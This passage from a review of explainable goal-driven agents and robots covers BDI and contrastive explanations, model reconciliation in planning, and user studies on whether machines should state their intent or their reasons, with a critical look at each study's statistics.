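A machine can state its reasons most easily if its programmers stored them in a readable form, as they do in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. The program holds a list of beliefs about the world, a list of goals, and a library of plans, each marked with the goal it serves and the conditions in which it applies. When a goal becomes active, the program looks for a plan whose conditions match its beliefs and commits to that plan, which becomes its intention.

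Suppose the hospital robot works this way. Its library has two plans for reaching the pharmacy, one by the main corridor, which applies when that corridor is clear, and one by the side corridor. Once "main corridor blocked" is on the robot's list of beliefs, only the side-corridor plan applies. To explain why the robot turned into the side corridor, the program only has to look up that belief.

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, in which the agent logs its past beliefs, goals and actions, and an algorithm selects a few entries when someone asks for an explanation. The selection matters because one action can have several correct explanations. For example, a boy opened a window both because he believed someone was outside and because he wanted to see who it was.

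Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* that "she did x because she intended to do x" explains nothing, whereas the beliefs and goals behind the intention explain the action.

### From a decision tree to an explanation

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how the selection works with an agent that fetches coffee. Its goals and plans form a tree:

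- Get coffee, by choosing one of these:
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available. Get a card (the agent's own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get the coffee.
  - Office coffee, if a colleague called Ann is in her office. Go there, get a pod, get the coffee.
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money. Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee.

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, and someone asks why. The program starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting goals, beliefs and preferences. It includes the goals above the action, but skips "get coffee" because "get kitchen coffee" is more informative. It includes the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. It also records a preference wherever the agent passed over an available option.

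| Explanation | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Full | All six factors: the agent wants kitchen coffee, has its own card, believes a staff card is available, believes Ann is out, prefers its own card to a colleague's, and prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee |
| Goal only | It wants kitchen coffee |
| Belief only | It has its own card, a staff card is available, and Ann is out |
| Contrastive ("Why not a colleague's card?") | It has its own card and prefers using it |

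A contrastive explanation answers "Why this and not that?" Winikoff uses the alternative to filter out factors that the two options share. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so factors such as Ann's absence and the price of shop coffee don't explain the choice between cards, and only two of the six factors remain.

The filter doesn't always shorten the explanation this much. For the question "Why didn't you go to the shop?", the same rules keep all six factors because the two options diverge at the top of the tree. On average, though, the reduction is large. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten factors.

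The preferences call for some caution because the basic method infers them from the agent taking one available option over another. A program that runs the first plan on its list that fits the situation would also produce "I prefer my own card", but that explanation would not be faithful to how the program chose. Winikoff notes that programmers can add explicit values to the tree, which would give the stated preference a basis in the program.

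### Goals or beliefs?

Citing every factor behind an action is tedious, so researchers have tried to find out which factors people want. Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, worked on virtual characters for training exercises, where trainees learn more if they understand why the characters act as they do. The researchers gave 20 trainees explanations from four algorithms and asked which were most useful. They used the answers to discuss when each type of explanation is suitable, and did not recommend one type for every action.

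The type of explanation people prefer also depends on the listener. *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared children's and adults' preferences for goal-based and belief-based explanations of a robot's actions, and found that adults favoured goal-based explanations more than children did. Kaptein's later thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, concludes that robots should personalise explanations because people differ in the type they prefer.

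Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, got a much more lopsided result. They asked 33 people from academic institutions to read scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The cups are on a table close to the robot, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. Participants rated six explanations of each surprising action from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

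| What the explanation contained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The unexpected action | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The robot's current intentions, at length | 3.34 |
| The robot's current beliefs, at length | 3.88 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| The key circumstances | 4.38 |

Explanations that gave the robot's goal did almost as badly as those that only named the action. This seems to conflict with the finding by Gyevnar and colleagues that people rate purpose-based explanations of a car's behaviour highly, but the listeners were in different positions. Someone watching a car doesn't know what it is trying to do. The kitchen user had given the order, so "I am loading the dishwasher" told them nothing new. They didn't know that the dishwasher door was closed. The useful factor is probably whichever one the listener is missing, so neither goals nor beliefs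 are more useful in general.

The study also examined when people want an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the ratings were coded as 1 to 5, the fitted equation gives a probability of wanting an explanation of about 42% for someone who was not surprised and 89% for someone in the middle of the scale. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, but the regression seems to treat the answers as independent, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

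Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms, one of which decides when to explain. For every action, the robot keeps a list of the actions each user expects next. If its next action isn't on that user's list, the robot explains the action and then adds it to the list. A nurse who sent the robot to the pharmacy and a visitor who has never seen it would have separate lists.

The other algorithm selects what to include. It gathers the conditions attached to the current plan's parent plans, then goes through the remaining actions in order until it finds one that changes one of those conditions. In the kitchen example, it would return the condition that the door is closed and the steps up to opening it, roughly "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it." This combines a reason with an announcement of intent.

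Adding an action to the list after one explanation is a crude way to model what a user has learned. If the hospital robot turns into the side corridor on Monday because of a trolley and on Tuesday because of visiting hours, the nurse gets an explanation only on Monday. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype but have not tested its explanations with users.

### Do contrastive explanations help?

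Winikoff tested contrastive explanations in an online survey. Removing careless or inconsistent answers left 104 participants. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. About a third got full explanations, a third got contrastive ones and a third got none. The table gives each group's median trust on a five-point scale.

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
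|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.50 |

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.04). Neither produced significantly more or less trust than no explanation. (One passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest either way.) In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who got no explanation.

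Explaining can therefore backfire, and Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. They do read badly. For example, the explanation for taking ingredients from a cupboard lists not having the ingredients, not having everything needed, and wanting to collect everything needed. In two of the drone scenarios, the full explanation includes a task of guiding a rescuer, although the drone's job was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions left that line out, which may account for some of their advantage.

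The other results are weaker. Contrastive explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding in one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance. Ratings of explanation quality didn't differ. Because the machines always behaved sensibly, the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would lower trust in a less trustworthy machine.

When participants saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. This explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but a reader may have been wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment, and the filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready.

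In the other example, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it did this instead of charging because it was not at the station yet. This leaves out the low battery, because that is a reason for flying to the station as well as for charging. The explanations in both examples correctly answer a question that few people would have asked, and Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

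A machine that can plan can also test the alternative a user asks about. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), one of the fuller accounts of this approach, treats the user's question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. When the nurse asks "Why not go straight on?", the planner solves the problem again with going straight on as a requirement. It can then report that the best such plan takes four minutes longer, or that none exists. This tells her what is wrong with her alternative according to the robot, but not necessarily which of her beliefs made it look better.

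### Correcting the observer's beliefs

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) object that most earlier planners explained decisions in terms of their own model, a "soliloquy" that helps only a listener who already shares that model. They propose model reconciliation, in which the planner looks for the observer's beliefs that make its plan look wrong and corrects them.

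The method uses two models of the same task. The machine's model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the actions available, with what each action requires, changes and costs. The observer's model covers the same things as the person sees them. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The machine has picked a plan that is optimal in its own model, but the observer can think of a cheaper one:

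C(π, machine's model) = C*(machine's model), but C(π, observer's model) > C*(observer's model)

An explanation is a set of corrections, E, that removes the second problem:

C(π, observer's model + E) = C*(observer's model + E)

Every correction to the person's model has to agree with the machine's model. A minimal explanation is the smallest set of corrections that, once accepted, leaves the person unable to find a better plan than the machine's. This makes the plan explicable without changing the machine's behaviour.

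### The robot with its arm out

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates inexplicable behaviour with a robot on a grid that takes a detour because its extended arm might hit a wall. The book assigns no costs to this example, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the arm is holding a drip stand and can't fold, and the direct route has four steps while the detour has seven.

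| Step | Cost in the observer's model | Cost in the machine's model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route: two steps of open floor | 2 | 2 |
| Direct route: heavy door | 1 | 2 |
| Direct route: narrow gap | 1 | 10 |
| **Direct route, total** | **4** | **14** |
| Detour: six steps of level floor | 6 | 6 |
| Detour: ramp | 1 | 2 |
| **Detour, total** | **7** | **8** |

The 10 stands for the damage the arm would probably do at the gap. The robot takes the detour because its total is 8, compared with 14 for the route through the gap. The observer counts every step as 1, so she thinks the robot is wasting three steps. The models differ in three facts, and the planner can check what would happen if she learned each one.

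| What the observer learns | Direct route | Detour | Which looks better to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | Direct route |
| "I am taking the long way round" | 4 | 7 | Direct route |
| The door is heavy | 5 | 7 | Direct route |
| The detour has a ramp | 4 | 8 | Direct route |
| The arm would hit the wall at the gap | 13 | 7 | Detour |
| All three facts | 14 | 8 | Detour |

The single fact "My arm would hit the wall" is enough to convince the observer that the detour is the best plan, even though she is still wrong about the door and the ramp.

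Announcing the detour changes none of the costs, so the route still looks three steps too long.

The example also shows why a robot can't just report the facts about the steps it is taking. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation limited to those facts a "plan patch". The reason for the detour lies on the route the robot avoided, but a plan patch would mention only the ramp, which makes the detour look even worse.

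### Searching for the smallest correction

To find a minimal explanation, the planner searches through versions of the observer's model. It first checks whether the plan is optimal in the model as it is. If not, it tries every version with one correction, then every version with two, and so on, stopping at the first in which the plan is optimal. Because it has already tried all smaller sets of corrections, no smaller explanation can exist.

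Each check requires solving a planning problem, and the number of versions doubles with every difference between the models, so ten differences give 1,024 versions. To save time, the search first tries corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best. It would try the door, the ramp and the gap before a fact about a lift that neither route uses.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems after randomly deleting parts of the observer's model. How much the method shortens explanations depends heavily on the task. Two or three corrections were enough in block-stacking problems with ten differences, and one or two were enough in planetary rover problems. In delivery problems, however, the minimal explanation contained at least four of the five differences.

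For one stacking problem, search time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten. The hardware was from 2017, but a faster computer doesn't remove the doubling. The researchers also tried a quicker test that doesn't check for optimality. On two delivery problems, it stopped at three corrections when five were necessary, so the plan would still have looked wrong.

A minimal explanation can also stop being valid later. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a real robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm automatically lowers the torso. An observer who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, and the single correction that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain this.

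But suppose she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. She doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan now seems to be missing a step. To prevent this, the robot would have to tell her both facts at the outset. The plan would then continue to make sense whatever else she learned about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation "monotonic". It is never shorter than the minimal explanation and usually takes longer to compute, so it suits a nurse who works with the robot every day better than a visitor.

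### What people do with corrections

A 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues), tested the idea on people. In the study's scenario, a robot is inside a building after a disaster. It has an up-to-date map, but its human commander outside has an old one that doesn't show the rubble or the newly opened paths.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes each by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimal ones the algorithm would produce. So people can pick out the decisive facts, but apparently do so only when they have a reason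 to be brief.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their outdated map and had to decide whether it was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. After seeing corrections to the map, participants judged the route correctly in the great majority of cases. Most also found the explanations easy to understand.

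This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because participants had to use the explanations. But the study did not compare the corrections with other kinds of message, such as an announcement of the robot's next move. A map also suits the method unusually well, because people can see at a glance that a path is blocked, while working out what follows from "tucking the arm lowers the torso" takes some thought.

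The explainers in the first study were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the route with the cost of specific alternatives, much as a contrastive explanation does. Others left out facts the commander could work out by watching the robot. If it drives through a corridor that is blocked on her map, she can conclude that the rubble isn't there. A robot that explains its actions afterwards may therefore need to explain less.

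### Guessing what the observer believes

The 2017 method assumes that the planner has an accurate copy of the observer's beliefs, in the same format as its own. In practice the planner has to guess those beliefs, and a small mistake can make the explanation fail. Suppose the nurse thinks the robot could fold its arm at a cost of 1. When she hears that the arm would hit the wall, she will think the robot could fold it and take the direct route for a total cost of 5, less than the detour's 7. She stays puzzled until she learns that the arm has to hold the drip stand, which the planner left out because it assumed she knew.

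Sreedharan and colleagues describe a way to plan for this kind of uncertainty. The planner marks the beliefs that the observer may or may not hold. Four such beliefs give 16 possible observers, and the planner looks for one set of corrections that would satisfy all of them. The corrections will satisfy all 16 if the plan is optimal for the observer who thinks the task is easiest and would work for the one who thinks it is hardest, so the planner doesn't need to check each one.

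The drawback is that some of the corrections will repeat what the actual listener already knows, which can annoy people and may reduce their trust in the robot. The robot can instead ask the listener what they know, which suits a commander at a desk better than a nurse carrying a tray. In the book's disaster example, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. She does, and this one answer shows that the plan already makes sense to her, so the robot has nothing left to explain.

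Knowing exactly what someone believes isn't enough to predict what she will conclude. The method assumes that the observer can find the best plan as well as the planner can. When the robot's route was the best one on their own map, participants in the second map study still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged caution, but participants evidently couldn't always tell that the route was optimal.

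Model reconciliation also corrects only the person's model. If the robot's map is out of date, the robot would still treat the nurse's correct belief as the error and try to persuade her that the corridor is blocked. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could dispute a correction and get the robot's model changed instead, but their search has no step for this.

### What a minimal explanation leaves out

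The same plan may have several minimal explanations. If the direct route has both a narrow gap and a locked door, either fact justifies the detour, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. The nurse might have a strong preference, since she can unlock the door. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, users attach different values to corrections that are equivalent in theory. Designers can weight corrections differently, but first they have to find out what people care about.

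Having two sufficient reasons also makes it harder to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Deleting either the gap or the locked door from the robot's map wouldn't change its route, because the other would still be there. "My arm would hit the wall" is true and justifies the detour, but it may give the nurse the false impression that the robot would go straight on if its arm were free.

Faithfulness depends on requiring corrections to agree with the machine's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, the same search would find false statements that make the plan look optimal. A planner could then justify the detour with an imaginary spill if that were the shortest explanation that satisfied the observer.

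### Machines without readable reasons

A BDI agent has explicit goals and beliefs, and a planner has a list of facts that can be compared with the observer's. A robot controlled by a neural network may have neither. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, none of which is labelled "corridor blocked". Sado and colleagues see this lack of a symbolic level as the main obstacle to explaining such systems. The problem can also affect BDI agents if a neural network supplies their beliefs. The hospital robot could then report its belief that the corridor is blocked, but could not explain why its camera software classified a shadow as a trolley.

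Sreedharan and colleagues discuss a workaround in which users supply concepts they understand, such as "next to a wall", and the researchers train a classifier to recognise each one in the machine's internal states. Software can then try out actions, note which concepts are present when they fail, and build an approximate model of the task in the user's vocabulary, from which it draws explanations. Because the classifiers make mistakes, the method also calculates a confidence level for each explanation. However, the explanations describe the approximate model, and the network may have chosen its action in some other way.

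Few researchers check whether a robot's explanations match its internal reasoning. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot et al., 2025) assessed eight studies of how robots and people reason about each other's mental states. All eight tested people's reactions, but none checked for this match. The gap matters more now that a language model can produce a plausible reason for any action, whether or not that reason led to it.

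## Experiments that compare intent with reasons

An experiment to find out which message helps the nurse more would need four groups of nurses. One group would hear only "I am going left to the pharmacy", another would hear only "The main corridor is blocked", a third would hear both, and the fourth would hear neither. Researchers rarely run all four groups. Most tell every participant what the machine plans to do and tell only some of them why.

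### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared giving drivers the car's intent, its reason, both, or neither in a driving simulator. The 64 participants, all students, sat in half a Ford Mustang facing three screens and drove a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked on its own when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalking pedestrian suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", one heard "Obstacle ahead", one heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and one heard no message.

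The researchers recorded collisions, speeding, missed traffic lights, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last differed significantly. Drivers who heard just "Car is braking" ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, while those who also heard "Obstacle ahead" did so 1.06 times. Among drivers who heard no announcement of the braking, "Obstacle ahead" made no difference.

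Koo and colleagues conclude that reasons keep driving performance good and that an announcement without a reason makes it dangerous. The data support the second claim better than the first, since the reason "Obstacle ahead" did no better than no message. But the second claim still rests on only one of six outcomes tested. The published test statistic for that outcome corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

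Drivers thought better of the car when they heard a reason. Their combined rating of it as intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable averaged 24.3 with a reason and 21.4 without one, on a scale that appears to run from 4 to 40. But the drivers who heard both parts, and drove most safely, also felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. (The paper describes higher scores on this measure as more positive, but its averages fit its conclusions only if higher scores are worse. The p-value should also be about 0.02, not below 0.001 as printed.)

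The researchers suspect that "Car is braking" made drivers passive, as if the car had taken over the steering too, and that the longer message was too much to process in an emergency. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

The study also can't show that drivers benefit from knowing a car's reasons, because "Obstacle ahead" is a fact about the road. A driver who still has to steer could use it even in a car with no automatic brakes. Researchers could separate the effect of knowing the car's reasons from the effect of learning about the road by adding a group that hears "Obstacle ahead" in a car that never brakes by itself. They could also give a reason that reveals nothing new about the road, such as "I brake when a crash is less than two seconds away".

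The message "Car is braking" is an equally weak test of announcing intent. It came only about a second before drivers would have noticed the braking anyway, because the simulator played a braking sound and pushed back on the pedal. "I am moving into the left lane" might have been more useful, since drivers couldn't have worked that out as easily.

### A plan or a reason on the screen

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) compared six displays in an online game. The 180 participants defended cities by shooting down missiles. About 30% of the missiles were not heading for a city, and moving clouds hid parts of the screen. An agent could move the crosshair for the participant, but it got 20% of its decisions wrong.

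Each participant played one session without help, one with the aiming agent, one with a display and one with both. A different group of 30 people used each display. The table covers the sessions with a display and no aiming agent. The F1 score combines the share of threatening missiles that participants hit with the share of their hits that were on threatening missiles, and a perfect score is 1. Trust is the average agreement with "I can trust the agent" on a scale from 1 to 7.

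| Display | What it showed | F1 score | Change from the group's unaided score | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat shapes | Which missiles the agent considered threats | 0.79 | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| Priority numbers | The order in which to hit them | 0.78 | +0.05 | 3.72 |
| Threat squares | How important each threat was | 0.77 | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| Missile paths | Where each missile was heading | 0.75 | +0.04 | 4.75 |
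| Agent's plan | The agent's route from target to target | 0.66 | −0.08 | 4.05 |
| Performance graph | How well the team was doing | 0.73 | +0.01 | 4.30 |

Priority numbers, threat squares and missile paths all helped performance by about the same amount, though some of that gain may be practice, because the unaided session always came first. The threat-shapes group scored lower with its display on than without it. According to the abstract, the displays of what the agent was doing (threat shapes and priority numbers) helped most, but the threat-shapes group was already better at the game. Its unaided score works out at 0.83, while the other groups scored between 0.71 and 0.74.

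The plan did worst on both measures, but no agent was carrying it out in these sessions. The lines on the screen showed a route that participants had to follow themselves or ignore, so the low score is little evidence against having a machine announce what it is about to do.

The sessions with the aiming agent are a better test of that. People who could see its plan took over the controls for less time than people who saw threat shapes, threat squares or missile paths. They also seem to have trusted the agent more than the threat-shapes group did. The paper's discussion section reports the opposite difference in trust, but the reported effect size fits the results section, which has the plan group trusting it more. It is unclear whether the extra reliance was good, because the agent was wrong a fifth of the time and the comparison doesn't separate those occasions from the rest.

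The missile paths come closest to displaying reasons. Daronnat and colleagues designed them to show why the agent aims at certain targets, and the paths got the highest trust rating. But no agent was aiming, so people were presumably rating the display rather than the agent. They could also check a path by watching where the missile went, and the path was useful to them however the agent used it. As with "Obstacle ahead", participants learned about both the world and the machine's reasons from the same message.

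### What cumulative levels leave out

Much of the remaining evidence comes from studies of people who supervise teams of unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants supervised such a team to defend a base. The most basic display showed a map with the vehicles and the agent's proposed routes. A fuller display added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also added the uncertainties in its plans. With the fuller displays, participants performed better and calibrated their trust more accurately, but they took longer to respond.

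Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) found similar benefits without the delay in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-UxV Management*. For each mission, their agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Participants who always accepted the first choice would have been right five times out of eight, so they could do better only by spotting some of the agent's mistakes. Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with the level of transparency.

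These results suggest that adding reasons to a display that already shows a plan can help. They don't show whether reasons are more useful than the plan, because each level in the base-defence study included everything from the level below, so nobody saw the agent's reasoning without its routes.

A cumulative design could have misled Koo and colleagues. It would have included only the two groups that heard "Car is braking", one with the reason and one without. Between those groups, the reason cut road-edge excursions from 2.81 to 1.06, so they might have concluded that drivers need reasons. The groups that a cumulative design omits showed that the reason did nothing for drivers who hadn't heard the announcement. The reason may have helped by clarifying a confusing announcement.

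A cumulative design also adds more to read at each level, so a gain could come from people looking at the screen for longer. Stowers and colleagues' participants responded more slowly with the fuller displays. To test this, a comparison group could see the same amount of extra text about something irrelevant to the choice, such as the vehicles' service history.

Some operators might plan just as well with a display that gives only the reasons, since it would resemble an ordinary decision aid that lists threats and fuel levels and leaves the planning to them. The practical argument for leaving out the reasons-only group is that an operator who has to approve a route will always see the route, so such a display may seem artificial. The choice between intent and reasons is more pressing for the hospital robot, because there may be time for only one sentence before the junction.

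### Catching a wrong suggestion

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on communicating reasons, from two experiments. In each, 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. When a possible hazard such as dense fog lay ahead, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a different route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three missions, six of them wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from their commander.

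In each experiment, one group read only the agent's suggestion, a second read the suggestion and the reason for it, and a third also read how many hours old the information was.

In the first experiment, people who read only the suggestions accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. Those who also read the reasons accepted 1.14, significantly fewer (p = 0.001). A third group, which was given the age of the information as well as the reasons, accepted 2.65, significantly more than the second group (p = 0.016).

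This result is stronger evidence about reasons than the driving study, because everyone had the same facts about the world. Icons on the map showed all three groups the hazards on the current route, and messages from the commander told them when a hazard had cleared. The extra text showed which fact the agent was relying on. If the agent planned to avoid fog that the commander had already reported gone, the participant could see the mistake. The nurse could likewise spot a mistake if the robot said the main corridor was blocked and she had just walked down it. Part of the text's effect may also have come from reminding participants to check the commander's messages.

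Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity for the poor result in the group that saw how old the information was. Nobody had told participants what to do with a report that was four hours old, and they seem to have deferred to the agent when in doubt. A rule of thumb, such as how quickly fog usually clears, might have made the report's age useful.

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons covered each icon and how much weight the agent gave it. The three groups accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong suggestions, and the differences were not significant. Wright and colleagues take the low figure for people who were given no reasons as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency.

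That reading leaves out the good suggestions that people turned down. The table converts the averages into percentages and adds d′, which measures how well people distinguish wrong suggestions from right ones, regardless of how readily they reject suggestions in general. A d′ of 0 means they can't tell the difference. The values are rough because they come from group averages.

| Experiment and message | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | d′ |
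|---|---|---|---|
| First: suggestion only | 46% | 7% | 1.4 |
| First: with reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 |
| First: with reason and age | 56% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Second: suggestion only | 83% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Second: with reasons | 85% | 32% | 1.5 |
| Second: with reasons and age | 75% | 26% | 1.3 |

Without reasons, people were about equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones in both experiments (1.4 and 1.5). Those with the fuller map rejected more suggestions, both good and wrong, and made no more correct decisions overall (13.2 out of 18, compared with 14.1). In the first experiment, by contrast, the reason improved people's judgement. They caught many more wrong suggestions and rejected hardly any more good ones.

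It is less clear why reasons didn't help in the second experiment. People already rejected most of the wrong suggestions, which left little room for improvement there, but they could still have rejected fewer good ones. The messages were much longer, with several hazards and weights to compare. Participants with lower working-memory scores accepted more wrong suggestions, which fits the idea that some people struggled to combine the information. A short reason that points to one checkable fact may help more than a complete one.

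The experiments also tested understanding directly by having participants select, after each decision, the reasons why the convoy was on its current route. Reading the agent's reasons did not significantly change these scores in either experiment, even where it helped people catch mistakes. Perhaps it helped them judge a particular suggestion without improving their general understanding of the situation.

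### Adding the plan to the reasons

One recent experiment starts with information about the surroundings and adds the robot's plan. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot led 12 people down a hallway by a rigid handle, like a guide dog. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model turned data from the robot into spoken messages of up to eight words.

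Each person made two trips with each of three versions:

- With obstacle information, the model received what the camera had detected and produced a message every three seconds.
- With obstacles and path, it also received the robot's planned route.
- With frequent messages, it received both kinds of data and a longer camera history, and produced a message every two seconds.

Participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations at 3.30 out of 5 for obstacles alone and 3.74 when the planned path was included. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p ≈ 0.07). The frequent version scored 3.26, significantly less than the slower version with the same kinds of content. If the researchers had compared only the obstacle version with the frequent one, the planned path would have appeared to add nothing.

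People liked hearing about an obstacle and then how to move around it. They also said they trusted the robot more once it had made the movement it announced. People can easily verify an announcement of intent, even with their eyes covered, because they can feel which way the handle pulls. However, the robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there.

The obstacle version didn't test reasons alone, because participants also heard what sounded like the robot's intent. One message was "Chairs detected left side, far away. Continue forward safely." The model had no access to the route in this version, so it must have inferred the advice to continue from the obstacles. The study also didn't test intent alone, because no version gave the path without the obstacles. The researchers collected only questionnaires, so the study can't show whether people anticipated the robot's turns any better.

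With 12 participants, the differences between blind and sighted people are only suggestive. The sighted participants found the frequent messages excessive. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded, and they liked hearing about an obstacle both when it was far away and when it was close. This matters for design because blindfolded volunteers may not be a good guide to what regular users want.

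### Performance, error detection, trust and workload

The table shows which combinations of messages five of these studies tested. Only the driving experiment covers all four.

| Study | Neither | Intent only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the reason was also a warning | Yes |
| Daronnat and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but with no agent following the plan in the main comparison | Yes, but the paths were useful in themselves | No |
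| Stowers and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wright and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young and colleagues | No | No | Partly, since messages included advice on movement | Yes |

The best-supported use of reasons is to help people catch a machine's errors when they already know what it proposes. The first convoy experiment shows this most directly, and Mercado and colleagues' results also suggest it. This use depends on people having something to check the reason against. A nurse who hasn't seen the main corridor, for example, can't tell a true report of a blockage from a false one. None of these experiments tested the kind of error that people can best catch when a machine states its intent, such as a robot heading for the pharmacy with samples meant for the laboratory.

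The evidence that giving reasons improves performance is weaker when the machine is working properly. In the driving study, reasons helped only when combined with an announcement, and in the missile game, a display of reasons did about as well as a list of priorities. The evidence for communicating intent isn't strong either, since showing an agent's intentions in the cooperative cooking game saved key presses but didn't significantly raise the team's score.

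Trust ratings are a poor guide to choosing which message an agent should show. In the first convoy experiment, the group that made the best decisions trusted the agent least. Its average rating was 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 for people who saw only the suggestion and 61.6 for those who also saw how old the information was. Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was significant. The group that trusted the agent most let through more than twice as many errors as the group that trusted it least.

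Information about uncertainty produces a similar mismatch. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two studies in which trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once the interface included uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a vehicle-management interface and found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the agent less usable, while operators' performance improved. People may reasonably like an agent less when it shows uncertainty and still make better use of it.

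Reasons seem to add little workload, at least in the laboratory. Mercado and colleagues found no increase, and Stowers and colleagues found no significant increase. The convoy experiments found no significant difference in overall scores on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. However, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper on the first convoy experiment, reports that physiological measures did not match the questionnaire results, so it is not certain that reasons added no workload.

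The convoy task also made reasons unusually easy to read, because the simulation paused once participants acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only when they had accepted or rejected it. They could read without neglecting the cameras or the road. The drivers in the braking study had no such pause, and adding a reason to an announcement made them feel worse. A nurse at a junction is in a situation closer to the drivers', since the robot keeps moving while she listens.

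## Where intent and reasons conflict and how systems combine them

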